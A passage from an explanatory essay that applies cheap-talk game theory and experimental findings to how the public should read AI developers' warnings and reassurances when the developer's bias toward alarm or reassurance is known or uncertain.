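| Mild | 0 to 0.193 | 0 to 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Moderate | 0.193 to 0.519 | 0.093 to 0.419 | 0.306 |
| Severe | 0.519 to 1 | 0.419 to 1 | 0.732 |

The expected loss falls to about 0.017. A known lean of 0.1 allowed only two messages. Here the average lean is 0.05, so the intervals, averaged over the two kinds of developer, need to widen only about half as much, though four shared messages still would not fit.

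More than three are possible, however, because the unbiased developer can send some messages that the alarm-leaning one would never want to copy. Even if its model is completely harmless, an alarm-leaning developer wants a precaution of 0.1, so it would not want to make a statement that lowers the precaution to 0.03.

In one such equilibrium, only the unbiased developer calls its model "harmless". It does so at danger levels up to 0.069, and the public responds with 0.034. The alarm-leaning developer of a harmless model sends the next message up, and the public responds with 0.103, almost exactly what that developer wants. Both kinds of developer use this message and the two above it, with cut-offs at 0.212 and 0.528 for the unbiased developer and 0.1 lower for the alarm-leaning one. The expected loss is 0.0163.

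Messages about low danger levels can be even more precise. In one equilibrium, an unbiased developer announces any danger level below about 0.093 exactly, and the public is right to believe it. The number of distinct messages is then unlimited, but the expected loss is still about 0.016 because the extra precision is only about models that are nearly harmless.

Nothing similar works at the top of the danger scale. If some phrase led the public to choose a precaution of 0.9, alarm-leaning developers with danger levels around 0.8 would use it, so the phrase couldn't mean 0.9. In the three-message equilibrium, an unbiased developer that has built the most dangerous model possible gets a precaution of only 0.73. Like the analyst who can't convey good news, this developer can't convey how dangerous its model is, though its warning still raises the precaution well above 0.5.

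A small chance that the developer leans toward alarm does only a little damage, even though Morgan and Stocken showed that any doubt rules out full honesty. If the chance were one in ten instead of one in two, the two kinds of developer could share five messages, and the expected loss would be about 0.005.

### Swapping the suspicion

If the public instead thinks the developer is either unbiased or reassurance-leaning, with a lean of minus 0.1, the numbers are the same with the scale reversed.

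| | Unbiased or alarm-leaning | Unbiased or reassurance-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased developer starts to warn at | 0.451 | 0.549 |
| Leaning developer starts to warn at | 0.351 | 0.649 |
| Precaution after a reassurance | 0.204 | 0.302 |
| Precaution after a warning | 0.698 | 0.796 |
| Where exact statements can be credible | below about 0.093 | above about 0.907 |
| Expected loss with two messages | 0.0245 | 0.0245 |

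The public can now take an extreme warning literally, but not a reassurance, which could come from either kind of developer. A reassurance-leaning developer never wants a precaution above 0.9, even for the most dangerous model possible, so it has no reason to imitate a developer that announces a danger of 0.95.

A listener who suspects a company of exaggerating danger has good reason to believe it when it calls a model harmless, just as one who suspects it of wanting lax rules can trust its gravest warnings. Both conclusions depend on ruling out the opposite bias, so a listener who thinks the company might lean either way can draw neither.

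### When a developer will be consulted again

The game so far has one round, but a developer that releases models every few weeks will soon have another to describe. Concern for its future can make the developer less truthful. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that an unbiased adviser may hide what it knows to avoid sounding like a biased one.

Morris's game is simpler than the running example because the truth has only two equally likely values, which here can stand for "safe" and "dangerous". The adviser gets a signal that is usually right and tells the decision maker "safe" or "dangerous". The decision maker then chooses a response, after which both learn the truth. The decision maker revises its opinion of the adviser, and the two play once more with a new question. An unbiased adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always wants the strongest possible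 response.

In the last round, neither kind of adviser has a reputation to protect. If messages carry any information, the unbiased adviser reports its signal honestly and the biased adviser always says "dangerous". A reputation for being unbiased makes a warning more effective in that round, so both kinds want to have one before it begins.

In the first round, the biased adviser warns more often than the unbiased one, so a warning is evidence of bias and a reassurance is evidence against it. Suppose the signal is right three times in four, the decision maker thinks the adviser is equally likely to be either kind, and a biased adviser always warns. By Morris's formulas, a warning that proves correct lowers the probability that the adviser is unbiased from 50% to 43%, and a false alarm lowers it from 50% to 20%. A reassurance raises it to 100%, even if the danger turns out to be real.

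If an unbiased developer warns of a real danger, the public responds better now but trusts the developer less next time. The developer might therefore understate the danger out of concern for the public, so that people will still listen when the next model is more dangerous.

Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, advice in the first round conveys no information. As the unbiased adviser warns less, a larger share of warnings comes from biased advisers, so warning does more damage to any adviser's reputation. The decision maker also pays less attention to the advice, so the biased adviser gains less by warning. A stronger wish to look unbiased therefore ends up making the two kinds of adviser impossible to tell apart.

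The later decision may need to matter much more than the present one, though. With the numbers above, and a biased adviser that cares equally about both rounds, an unbiased adviser can keep telling the truth as long as the present decision matters at least about a twelfth as much as the next one. So a developer would have a reason to understate a minor risk in an early model, but not a risk of catastrophe in the model it is about to release, unless it expected far larger decisions to follow. Morris notes that reputation destroys information when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which is also when losing the information does the least harm.

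The result has several other conditions:

- The adviser's information must be imperfect, and the adviser must be unable to prove afterwards what it knew. If the signal were always right, the public could treat every mistaken statement as proof of bias, and an adviser that cared enough about the future would tell the truth. Test results that outsiders can repeat would have a similar effect.
- The public must know which bias to suspect. Morris considers an unbiased adviser alongside two biased ones that pull in opposite directions with equal strength. With only two possible signals, the unbiased adviser can always tell the truth in equilibrium. With more signals, he expects messages to cluster in the middle.
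- The unbiased adviser must care about decisions and not about honesty for its own sake. An adviser that dislikes lying is more likely to separate itself from a biased one.
- The public must be unable to promise a reward for accurate advice, or to commit itself in advance to a particular response.

An AI developer fits some of these conditions better than others. Its judgement of how an AI system might behave outside the laboratory is imperfect and hard to verify. But the model assumes that the truth becomes known after each decision, and if a government successfully restricts a system, nobody may learn whether the system would have done harm.

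A developer's concern for its reputation can also help the public. A biased developer that wants influence later may warn less indiscriminately now, and the public may learn which kind of developer it is dealing with. Morris finds that either benefit can be larger or smaller than the harm from the unbiased adviser's silence, depending on the model's parameter values. Reputation can also distort unbiased advice in the opposite direction. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that in some circumstances an unbiased expert concerned for its reputation deliberately takes the unpopular position instead of avoiding it.

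### What advisers do when the lean is private

*Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, by Chung and Harbaugh, reports an experiment on whether unbiased people avoid the advice that a biased person would give. Eighty students at Indiana University played consultants and clients. The consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and which was worth nothing. The client could take either project or an outside option of varying value. If the client took the outside option, the consultant earned nothing.

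In one version, the client knew that the consultant earned $8 from either project. In another, half the consultants were paid this way and the rest earned $10 from A and $5 from B, but the client didn't know which kind of consultant they had. A recommendation of A was therefore suspect, like a warning from a developer that may gain from alarm.

When clients knew that the incentives were equal, consultants recommended B in only 10% of the cases in which A was better. When clients were unsure, consultants with the same equal incentives did so in 51% of such cases. Those with a reason to push A falsely recommended it in 56% of the cases in which B was better. These figures come from the last five of the ten rounds in each version. The unbiased consultants learned only gradually to recommend B when A was better, which suggests that they were responding to their clients' suspicion.

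Clients were suitably wary of recommendations for A but not of those for B. They accepted 72% of recommendations for B, when the best response to the consultants' actual behaviour was to accept 66%. If the public makes the same mistake, it will trust a suspected alarmist's reassurances too readily, because it overlooks that an unbiased developer also has a motive to offer them. The evidence for this mistake is thin, since Chung and Harbaugh treated the experiment as four independent sessions and found no statistically significant drop in the acceptance of B.

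The experiment also differs from Morris's model in that its consultants gained from an immediate sale rather than a better reputation, and even the "unbiased" ones wanted the client to buy something. A developer that cared only about the public's welfare might behave differently.

Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, studied advisers who shared the receiver's aims. In her experiment at the University of Toronto, 136 participants played 20 main rounds of a game. A seed was in one of three pots in a row, most likely the first, and the receiver earned more if the running sprinkler was closer to the seed. The first sprinkler was on by default, and the receiver could accept or reject a recommendation to switch.

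The recommendation had a one-in-three chance of coming from a person who knew where the seed was and earned the same as the receiver. Otherwise it came from a computer that always recommended the third sprinkler. Receivers therefore had good reason to reject a recommendation of the third sprinkler, and most did. So when the seed was in the third pot, the human adviser did best to recommend the second sprinkler, which receivers would accept and would give the seed at least some water.

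The best strategy involves understating for the listener's own good, and most advisers didn't follow it. In the first round, 21% followed it and 63% told the truth in every case. By the twentieth round, only 45% followed the best strategy, although advisers learned after each round how their receiver would have responded to every recommendation. Understating would have raised their expected earnings by an average of 11% when the seed was in the third pot.

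Ballyk then let the advisers choose a recommendation for each strategy the receiver might follow. When the receiver would reject the third sprinkler, 78% of advisers chose the best strategy, which suggests that most had not been telling the truth on principle. In a separate version of the experiment, she first asked advisers what they expected receivers to do. The share choosing the best strategy was between 36% and 84% higher than in the same round of the main experiment. Advisers seem to have understood the receivers' suspicion once they thought about it, but many didn't think about it unprompted.

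A company with a communications department is more likely to consider understating a warning, but whether it should depends on how the public responds to warnings it suspects. In Ballyk's game, a receiver who distrusted the strongest recommendation could only reject it, so an honest adviser did better with a milder one. In the running example, the public can scale its response down instead. A severe warning still gets a precaution of 0.73, so an unbiased developer that observes a danger at the top of the scale has no reason to soften it. A legislature that will either pass a strict law or do nothing is closer to Ballyk's game, while a regulator that can tighten its rules by degrees is closer to the running example.

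The upward pressure on an unbiased developer's announcements also has a rough parallel in the laboratory. *Lying aversion, lobbying, and context in a strategic communication experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2013) reports an experiment in which two senders advised one receiver about a number between −100 and 100. Everyone knew that one sender wanted the receiver's choice to be too low and the other wanted it to be too high, but only the sender concerned knew by how much. Each round, the computer drew a new size for each lean, from 0 to 50, so the average lean was an eighth of the scale.

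Over 24 to 32 rounds, most senders exaggerated more and more. Of the 66 senders, only 10 sent their least exaggerated message after their most exaggerated one. The senders' own leans and their opponents' past exaggeration could not fully explain the increase. Minozzi and Woon suggest that senders may have taken earlier exaggeration into account and then added a little of their own.

In some sessions the researchers called the senders "lobbyists" and told everyone that lobbyists might not benefit from telling the truth. At first these senders let their private biases influence their messages more than neutrally labelled senders did, but the difference disappeared by the last round. Receivers generally chose something close to the average of the two messages. As the messages grew more extreme, the two exaggerations cancelled out less reliably, and the receivers' choices became less accurate.

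## A developer equally likely to lean either way

Suppose the public is sure that a developer has a lean of 0.1 but thinks it equally likely to lean toward alarm or reassurance. The developer announces that it wants a precaution of 0.6. An alarm-leaning developer would say this at a danger level of 0.5, and a reassurance-leaning one at 0.7. The public can't tell which kind of developer it faces, so it chooses the average, 0.6.

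The developer therefore gets what it asked for and has no reason to ask for anything else. The public has no reason to adjust the developer's figure, because it is as likely to be too low as too high. This prevents the cycle of discounting and exaggeration that makes messages coarse when the public knows which way the developer leans.

This works only away from the ends of the scale. An alarm-leaning developer wants a precaution of at least 0.1 even if its model is harmless, so only a reassurance-leaning developer with a danger level of 0.15 would announce 0.05. The public would then choose a precaution of 0.15, and the developer, which wanted 0.05, would want to announce something else. Some vagueness therefore remains near 0 and 1.

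*To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (2003, revised 2004), a Concordia University working paper by Ming Li, studies this game. The expert knows the facts perfectly, but the listener doesn't know the direction of the expert's bias. Li reports that every equilibrium is a partition of the kind Crawford and Sobel described. The listener does better when the two directions are more evenly balanced and when the bias is smaller. When the two possible biases are equally large and equally likely, the game is simple enough to solve by hand.

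### Two messages

In the simplest case, the developer can only reassure or warn. Since the two leans mirror each other, the midpoint between the public's two responses is 0.5. A developer switches from reassuring to warning when the precaution it wants reaches that midpoint. An alarm-leaning developer wants 0.1 more precaution than the danger level, so it switches at a danger level of 0.4. A reassurance-leaning one wants 0.1 less, so it switches at 0.6.

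A reassurance could come from either type of developer. An alarm-leaning developer reassures at danger levels from 0 to 0.4, which average 0.2, and a reassurance-leaning one at levels from 0 to 0.6, which average 0.3. Because the second range is wider, a reassurance has a 60% chance of coming from a reassurance-leaning developer, and the public's best response is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.26. After a warning, the same reasoning gives 0.74. The halfway point between 0.26 and 0.74 is indeed 0.5, so neither the developer nor the public has a reason to change what it is doing.

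| | Public knows the direction | Public thinks either direction equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm-leaning developer starts to warn at | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reassurance-leaning developer starts to warn at | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Precaution after a reassurance | 0.15 (alarm-leaning) or 0.35 (reassurance-leaning) | 0.26 |
| Precaution after a warning | 0.65 (alarm-leaning) or 0.85 (reassurance-leaning) | 0.74 |
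| Expected loss to the public | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Two messages are most informative when the developer switches between them at 0.5, and uncertainty about which way it leans moves both cut-offs closer to that point. A public that knows the developer leans toward alarm responds to a warning with 0.65, while a public that doesn't know which way the developer leans responds with 0.74. Because the response is stronger under uncertainty, the alarm-leaning developer saves warnings for more dangerous models. The reassurance-leaning developer warns at a lower level of danger than it would if its bias were known, because a warning leads to a response of 0.74 instead of 0.85.

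The gain is the same for both kinds of developer. By symmetry, the public's expected loss is 0.026 in either case, so even a public listening to an alarm-leaning developer does better when it doesn't know which way the developer leans.

### Why the number of messages has no limit

When the public knows which way a developer leans, the intervals must keep widening, which limits the number of messages. If it considers both directions equally likely, the opposite temptations of the two kinds of developer offset each other, and the intervals don't need to widen.

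Any message other than the mildest and the most severe has two halfway points, one between its precaution and the next milder one, and one between its precaution and the next stricter one. An alarm-leaning developer sends the message when the danger level is between b below the lower halfway point and b below the upper one. A reassurance-leaning developer sends it when the danger level is between b above the lower halfway point and b above the upper one. These intervals are equally wide, so the public thinks either kind of developer is equally likely to have sent the message. The average danger level is b below the middle of the two halfway points in the first interval and b above it in the second, so the public's estimate is exactly that middle.

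For every middle message, the precaution must therefore lie midway between the halfway points on either side of it. This is possible only if the precautions are evenly spaced, with a gap d between neighbours.

The mildest message works differently because danger can't fall below 0. Let x be the halfway point between the two lowest precautions. An alarm-leaning developer sends the mildest message at danger levels from 0 to x − b, and a reassurance-leaning one from 0 to x + b. The average over both ranges is

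lowest precaution = (x² + b²) / (2x).

This precaution must also be half a gap below x, so it equals x − d/2. Setting the two expressions equal gives x² − dx − b² = 0, which has one positive solution:

x = [d + √(d² + 4b²)] / 2, and so the lowest precaution is √(d² + 4b²) / 2.

The highest precaution lies the same distance below 1. Adding the two end distances to the n − 1 gaps between n precautions must give the length of the whole scale:

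(n − 1)d + √(d² + 4b²) = 1.

For two messages and a lean of 0.1, this gives a gap of 0.48, which is the distance between 0.26 and 0.74.

If b is below 1/2, the equation has a solution for every number of messages. When d is 0, the left-hand side is 2b, which is less than 1. It rises steadily as d grows, so it equals 1 at some positive gap d. More messages make that gap smaller. By contrast, Crawford and Sobel's condition for a known lean fails for any lean above 0 once there are enough messages.

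For the running example, the results are:

| Messages | Gap between precautions | Lowest and highest precaution | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | – | 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.260 and 0.740 | 0.0257 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.186 and 0.814 | 0.0157 |
| 4 | 0.231 | 0.153 and 0.847 | 0.0124 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0.135 and 0.865 | 0.0110 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.109 and 0.891 | 0.0092 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 and 0.900 | 0.0087 |

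Most of the benefit comes from the first few messages. Going from two messages to five cuts the expected loss by more than half, while going from five to infinitely many reduces it by only another 0.002. A developer and a public that share five danger ratings would therefore lose little by never adding finer ones.

The table lists infinitely many equilibria, and the theory doesn't settle which one people would reach. Babbling is also an equilibrium, as in every version of the game. Both sides expect to do better with more messages. Before it learns the danger level, the developer has an expected loss of 0.026 with two messages, 0.013 with three, and 0.003 in the limit as the number of messages grows. But Chen and colleagues' argument for the most informative equilibrium was about a known bias, so applying it here would require further proof.

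In the running example, the public gains from not knowing which way the developer leans in every equilibrium except babbling, though the size of the gain depends on the equilibrium. Even the two-message equilibrium, with a loss of 0.026, is better for the public than the best equilibrium for a known direction. This no longer holds when the lean is very small. A developer with a known lean of 0.01 can send seven messages, for a loss of 0.0033. If its direction were unknown, the public would do better only in an equilibrium with at least six messages.

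### Larger leans

If the public knows that a developer leans toward alarm, the developer can convey nothing once its lean reaches 1/4. If the public doesn't know which way it leans, some communication is possible up to a lean of 1/2. *Cheap talk con incertidumbre en las preferencias del experto* (Calderón Sánchez, 2009), on experts with uncertain preferences, reports the same thresholds, 1/4 for Crawford and Sobel's game and 1/2 for Li's.

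A reassurance from a developer known to lean toward alarm would have to mean that the model was close to harmless, but it can mean much less when the direction is unknown. With a lean of 1/4, for example, a reassurance-leaning developer reassures at all danger levels up to 0.75, so the public responds to a reassurance with about 0.31. An alarm-leaning developer with a nearly harmless model prefers that response to the 0.69 that would follow a warning. It therefore reassures whenever the danger level is below 0.25, which conveys something about its model that it couldn't have conveyed if the public had known its interests.

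The next table compares the public's expected losses for several leans.

| Size of lean | Direction known, best equilibrium | Direction unknown, two messages | Direction unknown, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 (7 messages) | 0.0209 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.0132 (4 messages) | 0.0216 | 0.0015 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 (2 messages) | 0.0257 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 (1 message) | 0.0482 | 0.0417 |
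| 0.40 | 0.0833 (1 message) | 0.0752 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 (1 message) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The last column comes from the formula b² − 4b³/3, which rises with b up to 1/2. This agrees with Li's finding that the listener does better when the bias is smaller. At b = 1/4, the public can eliminate half the loss it would suffer if it heard nothing. At b = 0.4, it can eliminate only about a tenth, so communication is worth little well before it disappears.

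The developer's warnings stop being informative about the danger when its lean reaches 1/2, because the direction of the lean then determines which side of 0.5 it wants the precaution to be on, except at the extremes of danger. An alarm-leaning developer wants a precaution of at least 0.5 whatever the danger, and a reassurance-leaning one never wants more than 0.5. If two messages led to precautions on either side of 0.5, the alarm-leaning developer would always send the one that led to the higher precaution, and the reassurance-leaning developer would always send the other. The public would learn which way the developer leaned but nothing about the danger, so it would choose 0.5 after either message.

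### When the developer names its own precaution

As the number of messages grows, the gaps between precautions shrink, and in the limit the developer names the precaution it wants. The public grants any request between 0.1 and 0.9. When the danger level is 0.35, for example, an alarm-leaning developer asks for 0.45 and gets it. This limit is itself an equilibrium, and it is a partition, consistent with Li's result, if a single point counts as an interval.

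The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested also tended to announce the true number plus their own lean. This would be equilibrium behaviour over most of the scale if the listener thought the two directions of lean equally likely.

If the public knew the developer's lean, it would also do well to let the developer set the precaution, but it would have to bind itself not to subtract 0.1 afterwards. When the direction is unknown, the public needs no such promise, because granting the request is already its best response.

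With an alarm-leaning developer, the precaution is too high by b at danger levels from 0 to 1 − 2b, which adds (1 − 2b)b² to the expected loss. Above 1 − 2b, the developer asks for the highest precaution on offer, 1 − b. The error then runs from b too high to b too low as the danger rises, which adds 2b³/3. The total is b² − 4b³/3, and it is the same for a reassurance-leaning developer because the calculation is identical with the scale reversed. For a lean of 0.1, the expected loss is about 0.0087.

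The same comparison is easier to picture in plain distance than in squared gaps. When the public knows that the developer leans towards alarm, the precaution misses the danger level by 0.145 on average and by as much as 0.35. In the limit with an unknown direction, the average miss is 0.09, and no miss exceeds 0.1.

### What the public still cannot learn

The precaution is nevertheless wrong almost every time. When the public grants a request for 0.6, it knows that the danger level is either 0.5 or 0.7. It picks the middle because a certain error of 0.1 gives a squared loss of 0.01, while guessing a side would give an error of 0.2 half the time, for an average squared loss of 0.02. Further talk can't reveal the true level, because a developer at 0.5 and one with the opposite bias at 0.7 want the same precaution and would say the same things to get it.

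The public learns less at the top of the scale. An alarm-leaning developer sends the same strongest warning for every danger level above 0.8, because it wants precaution of 0.9 or more and no message will get the public to take more than 0.9. So the public can't distinguish a model with a danger level of 0.8 from one that is as dangerous as possible. A reassurance-leaning developer also asks for 0.9 if its model is as dangerous as possible. At the bottom of the scale, a reassurance-leaning developer asks for 0.1 at every danger level below 0.2.

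A ceiling of 0.9 is still higher than the public's response to a warning from a developer whose direction of bias it knows, which is 0.65 or 0.85 in the running example, depending on the direction. But when the developer leans towards alarm, the public will miss small differences near the top of the scale, and such a difference could decide whether a government should permit a model at all.

The public might hope to work out a developer's direction from the company's own warnings. A very severe warning sounds like something that only an alarm-leaning company would say. In any equilibrium with a finite number of messages, though, both kinds of developer use every one of them, so long as the lean is below 1/2. The proof takes two lines, with x now standing for the halfway point between the two highest precautions:

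1. If a reassurance-leaning developer never sent the strongest warning, it would prefer the next one down even at a danger level of 1, where it wants 1 − b. So x would be at least 1 − b.
2. The strongest warning would then come only from alarm-leaning developers with danger levels from x − b to 1, and the public would respond with their average, (1 + x − b)/2. That is no higher than x, yet the highest precaution must lie above x, so the assumption is false.

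By the same argument in reverse, an alarm-leaning developer sometimes sends the mildest message. Both kinds of developer therefore send both the mildest and the most alarming messages. Since the precaution a developer wants rises smoothly with the danger level, each kind also sends every message in between at some danger level.

So no message proves which way the developer leans, but the extreme ones are evidence, while those in the middle leave the odds at 50–50. With two messages, 60% of warnings come from alarm-leaning developers. For the strongest warning, the share is 72% with five messages and 83% with ten. As the number of messages grows without limit, a reassurance-leaning developer sends the strongest warning only if its model is as dangerous as possible, so the public can be practically certain that a developer who sends it leans towards alarm.

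The public might learn more about which way a developer leans once it knows the true danger level. With two messages, the two kinds of developer speak differently only at danger levels between 0.4 and 0.6. If the level later turned out to be 0.5, the public could infer the developer's lean from whether it had warned or reassured. In the limit, the two kinds ask for different precautions at every danger level, so learning the true level would always reveal the lean. Equal odds may therefore describe a developer's first few statements better than its later ones, if the public finds out how dangerous the developer's systems were.

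A developer could also say which way it leans, but if the public believed such claims, it would gain by lying. In the running example, an alarm-leaning developer has an expected loss of 0.041 if it admits its lean and 0.021 if it convincingly claims the opposite one, because the public then responds to both of its messages with more precaution. A company that gains from strict rules would want people to think it gains from lax ones, and vice versa, so the public would ignore what either company says about its lean.

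Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, prove a similar result for an expert whose bias is one of two sizes. The expert can state its bias before it learns the facts, with no direct penalty for lying. With a single expert, they find no equilibrium in which that statement is reliably true, unless the listener ignores all later advice. The listener can try to reward an expert for admitting the larger bias by agreeing to use a richer set of messages with it. But any reward large enough to keep that expert honest also tempts an expert with the smaller bias to claim the larger one.

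### When the size of the lean is uncertain too

People who argue about AI companies rarely agree on the strength or direction of a company's motives. But the calculation so far has assumed that the public knows exactly how far the developer leans.

Calderón Sánchez supposes that the expert's bias could be anything from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. The average bias is zero, as it is with leans of 0.1 and −0.1 at equal odds, but he proves that no equilibrium has more than three messages. In the running example, the public would respond to the three messages with precautions of about 0.41, 0.5 and 0.59. The developer would send the middle one only about 4% of the time, and the expected loss would be 0.076, only slightly below the 0.083 from hearing nothing.

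Suppose a developer wants a precaution of 0.5, the middle of the scale. Its model could be harmless and its lean 0.5, or its model could be as dangerous as possible and its lean −0.5, and every case in between is equally likely. The public would therefore learn nothing about the danger from knowing what the developer wants, so dividing the middle of the scale into finer messages would not help.

This result seems to depend on how large the leans can be. Leans in Calderón Sánchez's model average 0.5 in size, which is where communication ends in Li's. If the developer's lean were equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1, the equations above, once adjusted, would allow at least fourteen messages, with an expected loss of about 0.003. The public would do better than it does with leans of exactly 0.1 and −0.1, because most of the possible leans would be smaller. So the public needs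 to be able to rule out very large leans, but it doesn't need to know the lean's exact size.

Calderón Sánchez also points out a benefit of this uncertainty. In his three-message equilibrium, an expert with a bias as large as 0.54 still adjusts its message to the facts. If the listener knew the bias was that large, it would learn nothing from the expert. The listener responds to the message because the expert's bias might be much smaller, and that response gives a heavily biased expert a reason to take the facts into account when choosing what to say.

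### Does doubt about motives not make talk less useful?

The public learns more from a developer when it knows less about that developer's interests. This may seem odd, because people usually discount what a speaker says when they doubt the speaker's motives, and the case of an honest company under suspicion supports doing so.

But the comparison in that objection is with an unbiased developer. If the public could be sure that a developer had no lean, it could take every statement at face value and lose nothing. Here, the developer has a lean of 0.1 whatever the public thinks of it. If the public knew for certain whether it leaned towards alarm or reassurance, the expected loss would be 0.031 in either case. Doubt about the direction reduces that loss, even though doubt about whether a developer leans at all does harm when it has no lean.

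In the previous case, where the developer was equally likely to be unbiased or alarm-leaning, the public's expected loss was about 0.016 in the more informative equilibria. Replacing the unbiased developer with a reassurance-leaning one can reduce that loss to 0.0087, even though the developer is then certain to be biased.

The public loses accuracy for two reasons. First, it can't correct for a lean it doesn't know. If the developer leans by 0.1 in an unknown direction, this loss is at most 0.01. Second, messages become coarse because the developer tries to counteract the discount that the public applies on average. A developer known to lean toward alarm causes only the second loss, which is 0.031. A developer equally likely to lean either way causes only the first, if the vocabulary is rich enough, because the average discount is zero. A developer that could be either unbiased or alarm-leaning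 causes both.

The usual argument for making experts' interests public overlooks the second kind of loss. In *Clearly Biased Experts*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008) describe the argument, that a listener who knows an expert's biases can see through them, and reply that the expert may just exaggerate further. They cite Li and Madarász (2008), *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, as showing that when the direction of a bias is uncertain, revealing it always hurts communication. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, limit this finding to biases that are not too large. That fits the arithmetic here, since beyond a lean of 1/2 the public learns nothing about the danger with or without disclosure.

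Knowing a speaker's motives helps a listener if the speaker doesn't realise the listener knows them. Suppose the developer still believed the public didn't know which way it leaned, and asked for 0.6 as before, but the public had learned that it leaned towards alarm. The public would subtract 0.1 and get the danger level exactly right, except in the band above 0.8, where all the warnings are the same. Its expected loss would fall from 0.0087 to 0.0007. If the developer then found out what the public knew, it would start to exaggerate, and the loss would rise to 0.031.

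## A developer more likely to lean one way than the other

Few people who have followed a company for a while would put the odds at exactly even. They might think that it probably gains from alarm but may gain from reassurance. Let p be the probability that the developer leans toward alarm. Its lean is then b with probability p and −b with probability 1 − p, and the average lean is

μ = pb − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b.

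If b is 0.1 and the odds are 60:40 that the developer leans towards alarm rather than reassurance, its average lean is 0.02 towards alarm. The public can interpret a message almost as if it knew the developer's lean was 0.02.

### Why the average lean sets the coarseness

Take any message between the mildest and the most severe, and let x and x′ be the points halfway between its precaution and the two neighbouring ones. As at even odds, both kinds of developer send the message over equally wide intervals of danger, shifted down by b for the alarm-leaning kind and up by b for the other. Hearing it therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and the public averages the two midpoints using those odds:

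precaution = (x + x′)/2 − μ.

The public would choose the same precaution if it knew the lean to be exactly μ. The rest of Crawford and Sobel's argument then holds with μ in place of b, so each gap between neighbouring precautions must be 4μ wider than the gap below it. This widening disappears when the developer is equally likely to lean either way, because μ is then zero, and is greatest when the public is certain of the direction.

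The public still doesn't know which way the developer leans, and this adds an error that no choice of messages can remove. Let σ² be the variance of the possible leans, meaning their average squared distance from μ. With leans of b and −b, the variance is b² − μ². For a middle message whose halfway points are a distance w apart, the average squared error is w²/12 + σ². The first term comes from the vagueness of the message and the second from the unknown direction of the lean.

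The spread affects the precautions themselves only at the two ends of the scale, where danger can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. Let u be the average cut-off between the two mildest messages, with each kind's cut-off weighted by its probability. Then

lowest precaution = u/2 + σ²/(2u).

If the developer's lean were known, the lowest precaution would be u/2. The second term appears because the mildest message comes disproportionately from reassurance-leaning developers, who understate their models' danger. The same correction lowers the highest precaution.

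With b = 0.1, these equations give the following results. The last column shows the expected loss if the public knew the lean was exactly μ.

| Odds of alarm to reassurance | Average lean μ | Most messages possible | Expected loss | Loss with a known lean of μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| 90:10 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.0262 | 0.0263 |
| 80:20 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.0217 | 0.0189 |
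| 70:30 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.0174 | 0.0132 |
| 60:40 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.0131 | 0.0065 |
| 55:45 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.0109 | 0.0033 |
| 50:50 | 0 | no limit | 0.0087 | 0 |

If the odds favour reassurance instead, the losses are the same and the precautions are reversed. At 90:10, 70:30 and 55:45, the number of messages is the same as Hasani Balyani and colleagues give for a known lean equal to the average lean, μ. The numbers differ at 75:25, where the average lean is 0.05 and four messages fit, although a known lean of 0.05 allows only three. They also differ at 51:49, where fifteen messages fit, although a known lean of 0.002 allows sixteen.

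The loss rises almost linearly, by about 0.0044 for every ten percentage points that the probability moves away from even. This agrees with Li's finding that the listener does better when the two directions are more balanced. Counting messages can be misleading here too, because the smallest doubt that the developer leans toward alarm makes a third message possible, but at 90:10 the developer uses it only about 6% of the time.

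### The 60:40 case

At 60:40, the gaps between precautions must widen by 4 × 0.02, or 0.08, at each step. With five messages there are four gaps, and the conditions at the two ends of the scale fix the first gap at 0.057 and the lowest precaution at 0.098. The others follow:

| Message | Alarm-leaning developer sends it at | Reassurance-leaning developer sends it at | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
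| Mildest | 0 to 0.027 | 0 to 0.227 | 0.098 |
| Mild | 0.027 to 0.123 | 0.227 to 0.323 | 0.155 |
| Moderate | 0.123 to 0.300 | 0.323 to 0.500 | 0.292 |
| Severe | 0.300 to 0.557 | 0.500 to 0.757 | 0.508 |
| Most severe | 0.557 to 1 | 0.757 to 1 | 0.805 |

When an alarm-leaning developer sends the moderate message, the danger level averages 0.212. When a reassurance-leaning developer sends it, the average is 0.412. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.292. A sixth message would not fit, because even if the mildest message covered the smallest possible range, six messages would need a scale about 1.1 long.

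Both kinds of developer use all five messages. They must do so at any odds short of certainty, because the proof for even odds did not rely on the odds being even. Still, the mildest message comes from a reassurance-leaning developer 85% of the time, and the most severe from an alarm-leaning one 73% of the time.

The public can distinguish more finely among mild statements than among grave ones, because the developer is more likely to lean toward alarm. But the 40% chance that it leans toward reassurance raises the precaution taken after the most severe warning to 0.805, from 0.65 when the public is sure that the developer leans toward alarm.

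### When one possible lean is stronger than the other

The two possible leans need not be equally strong. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that a company leans toward reassurance by 0.1, because it would like to sell its model a little sooner, and a one-in-four chance that it leans toward alarm by 0.3, because it hopes for rules that would cripple its rivals. The average lean is then 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.

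A developer that wants a precaution of 0.6 could then have the strong lean and a model with a danger level of 0.3, or the mild lean and a model with a danger level of 0.7. The second case is three times as likely, so the average danger level is 0.6 and the public can again grant the request. The rare strong lean and the common mild one cancel on average, so over most of the scale the developer can choose the precaution.

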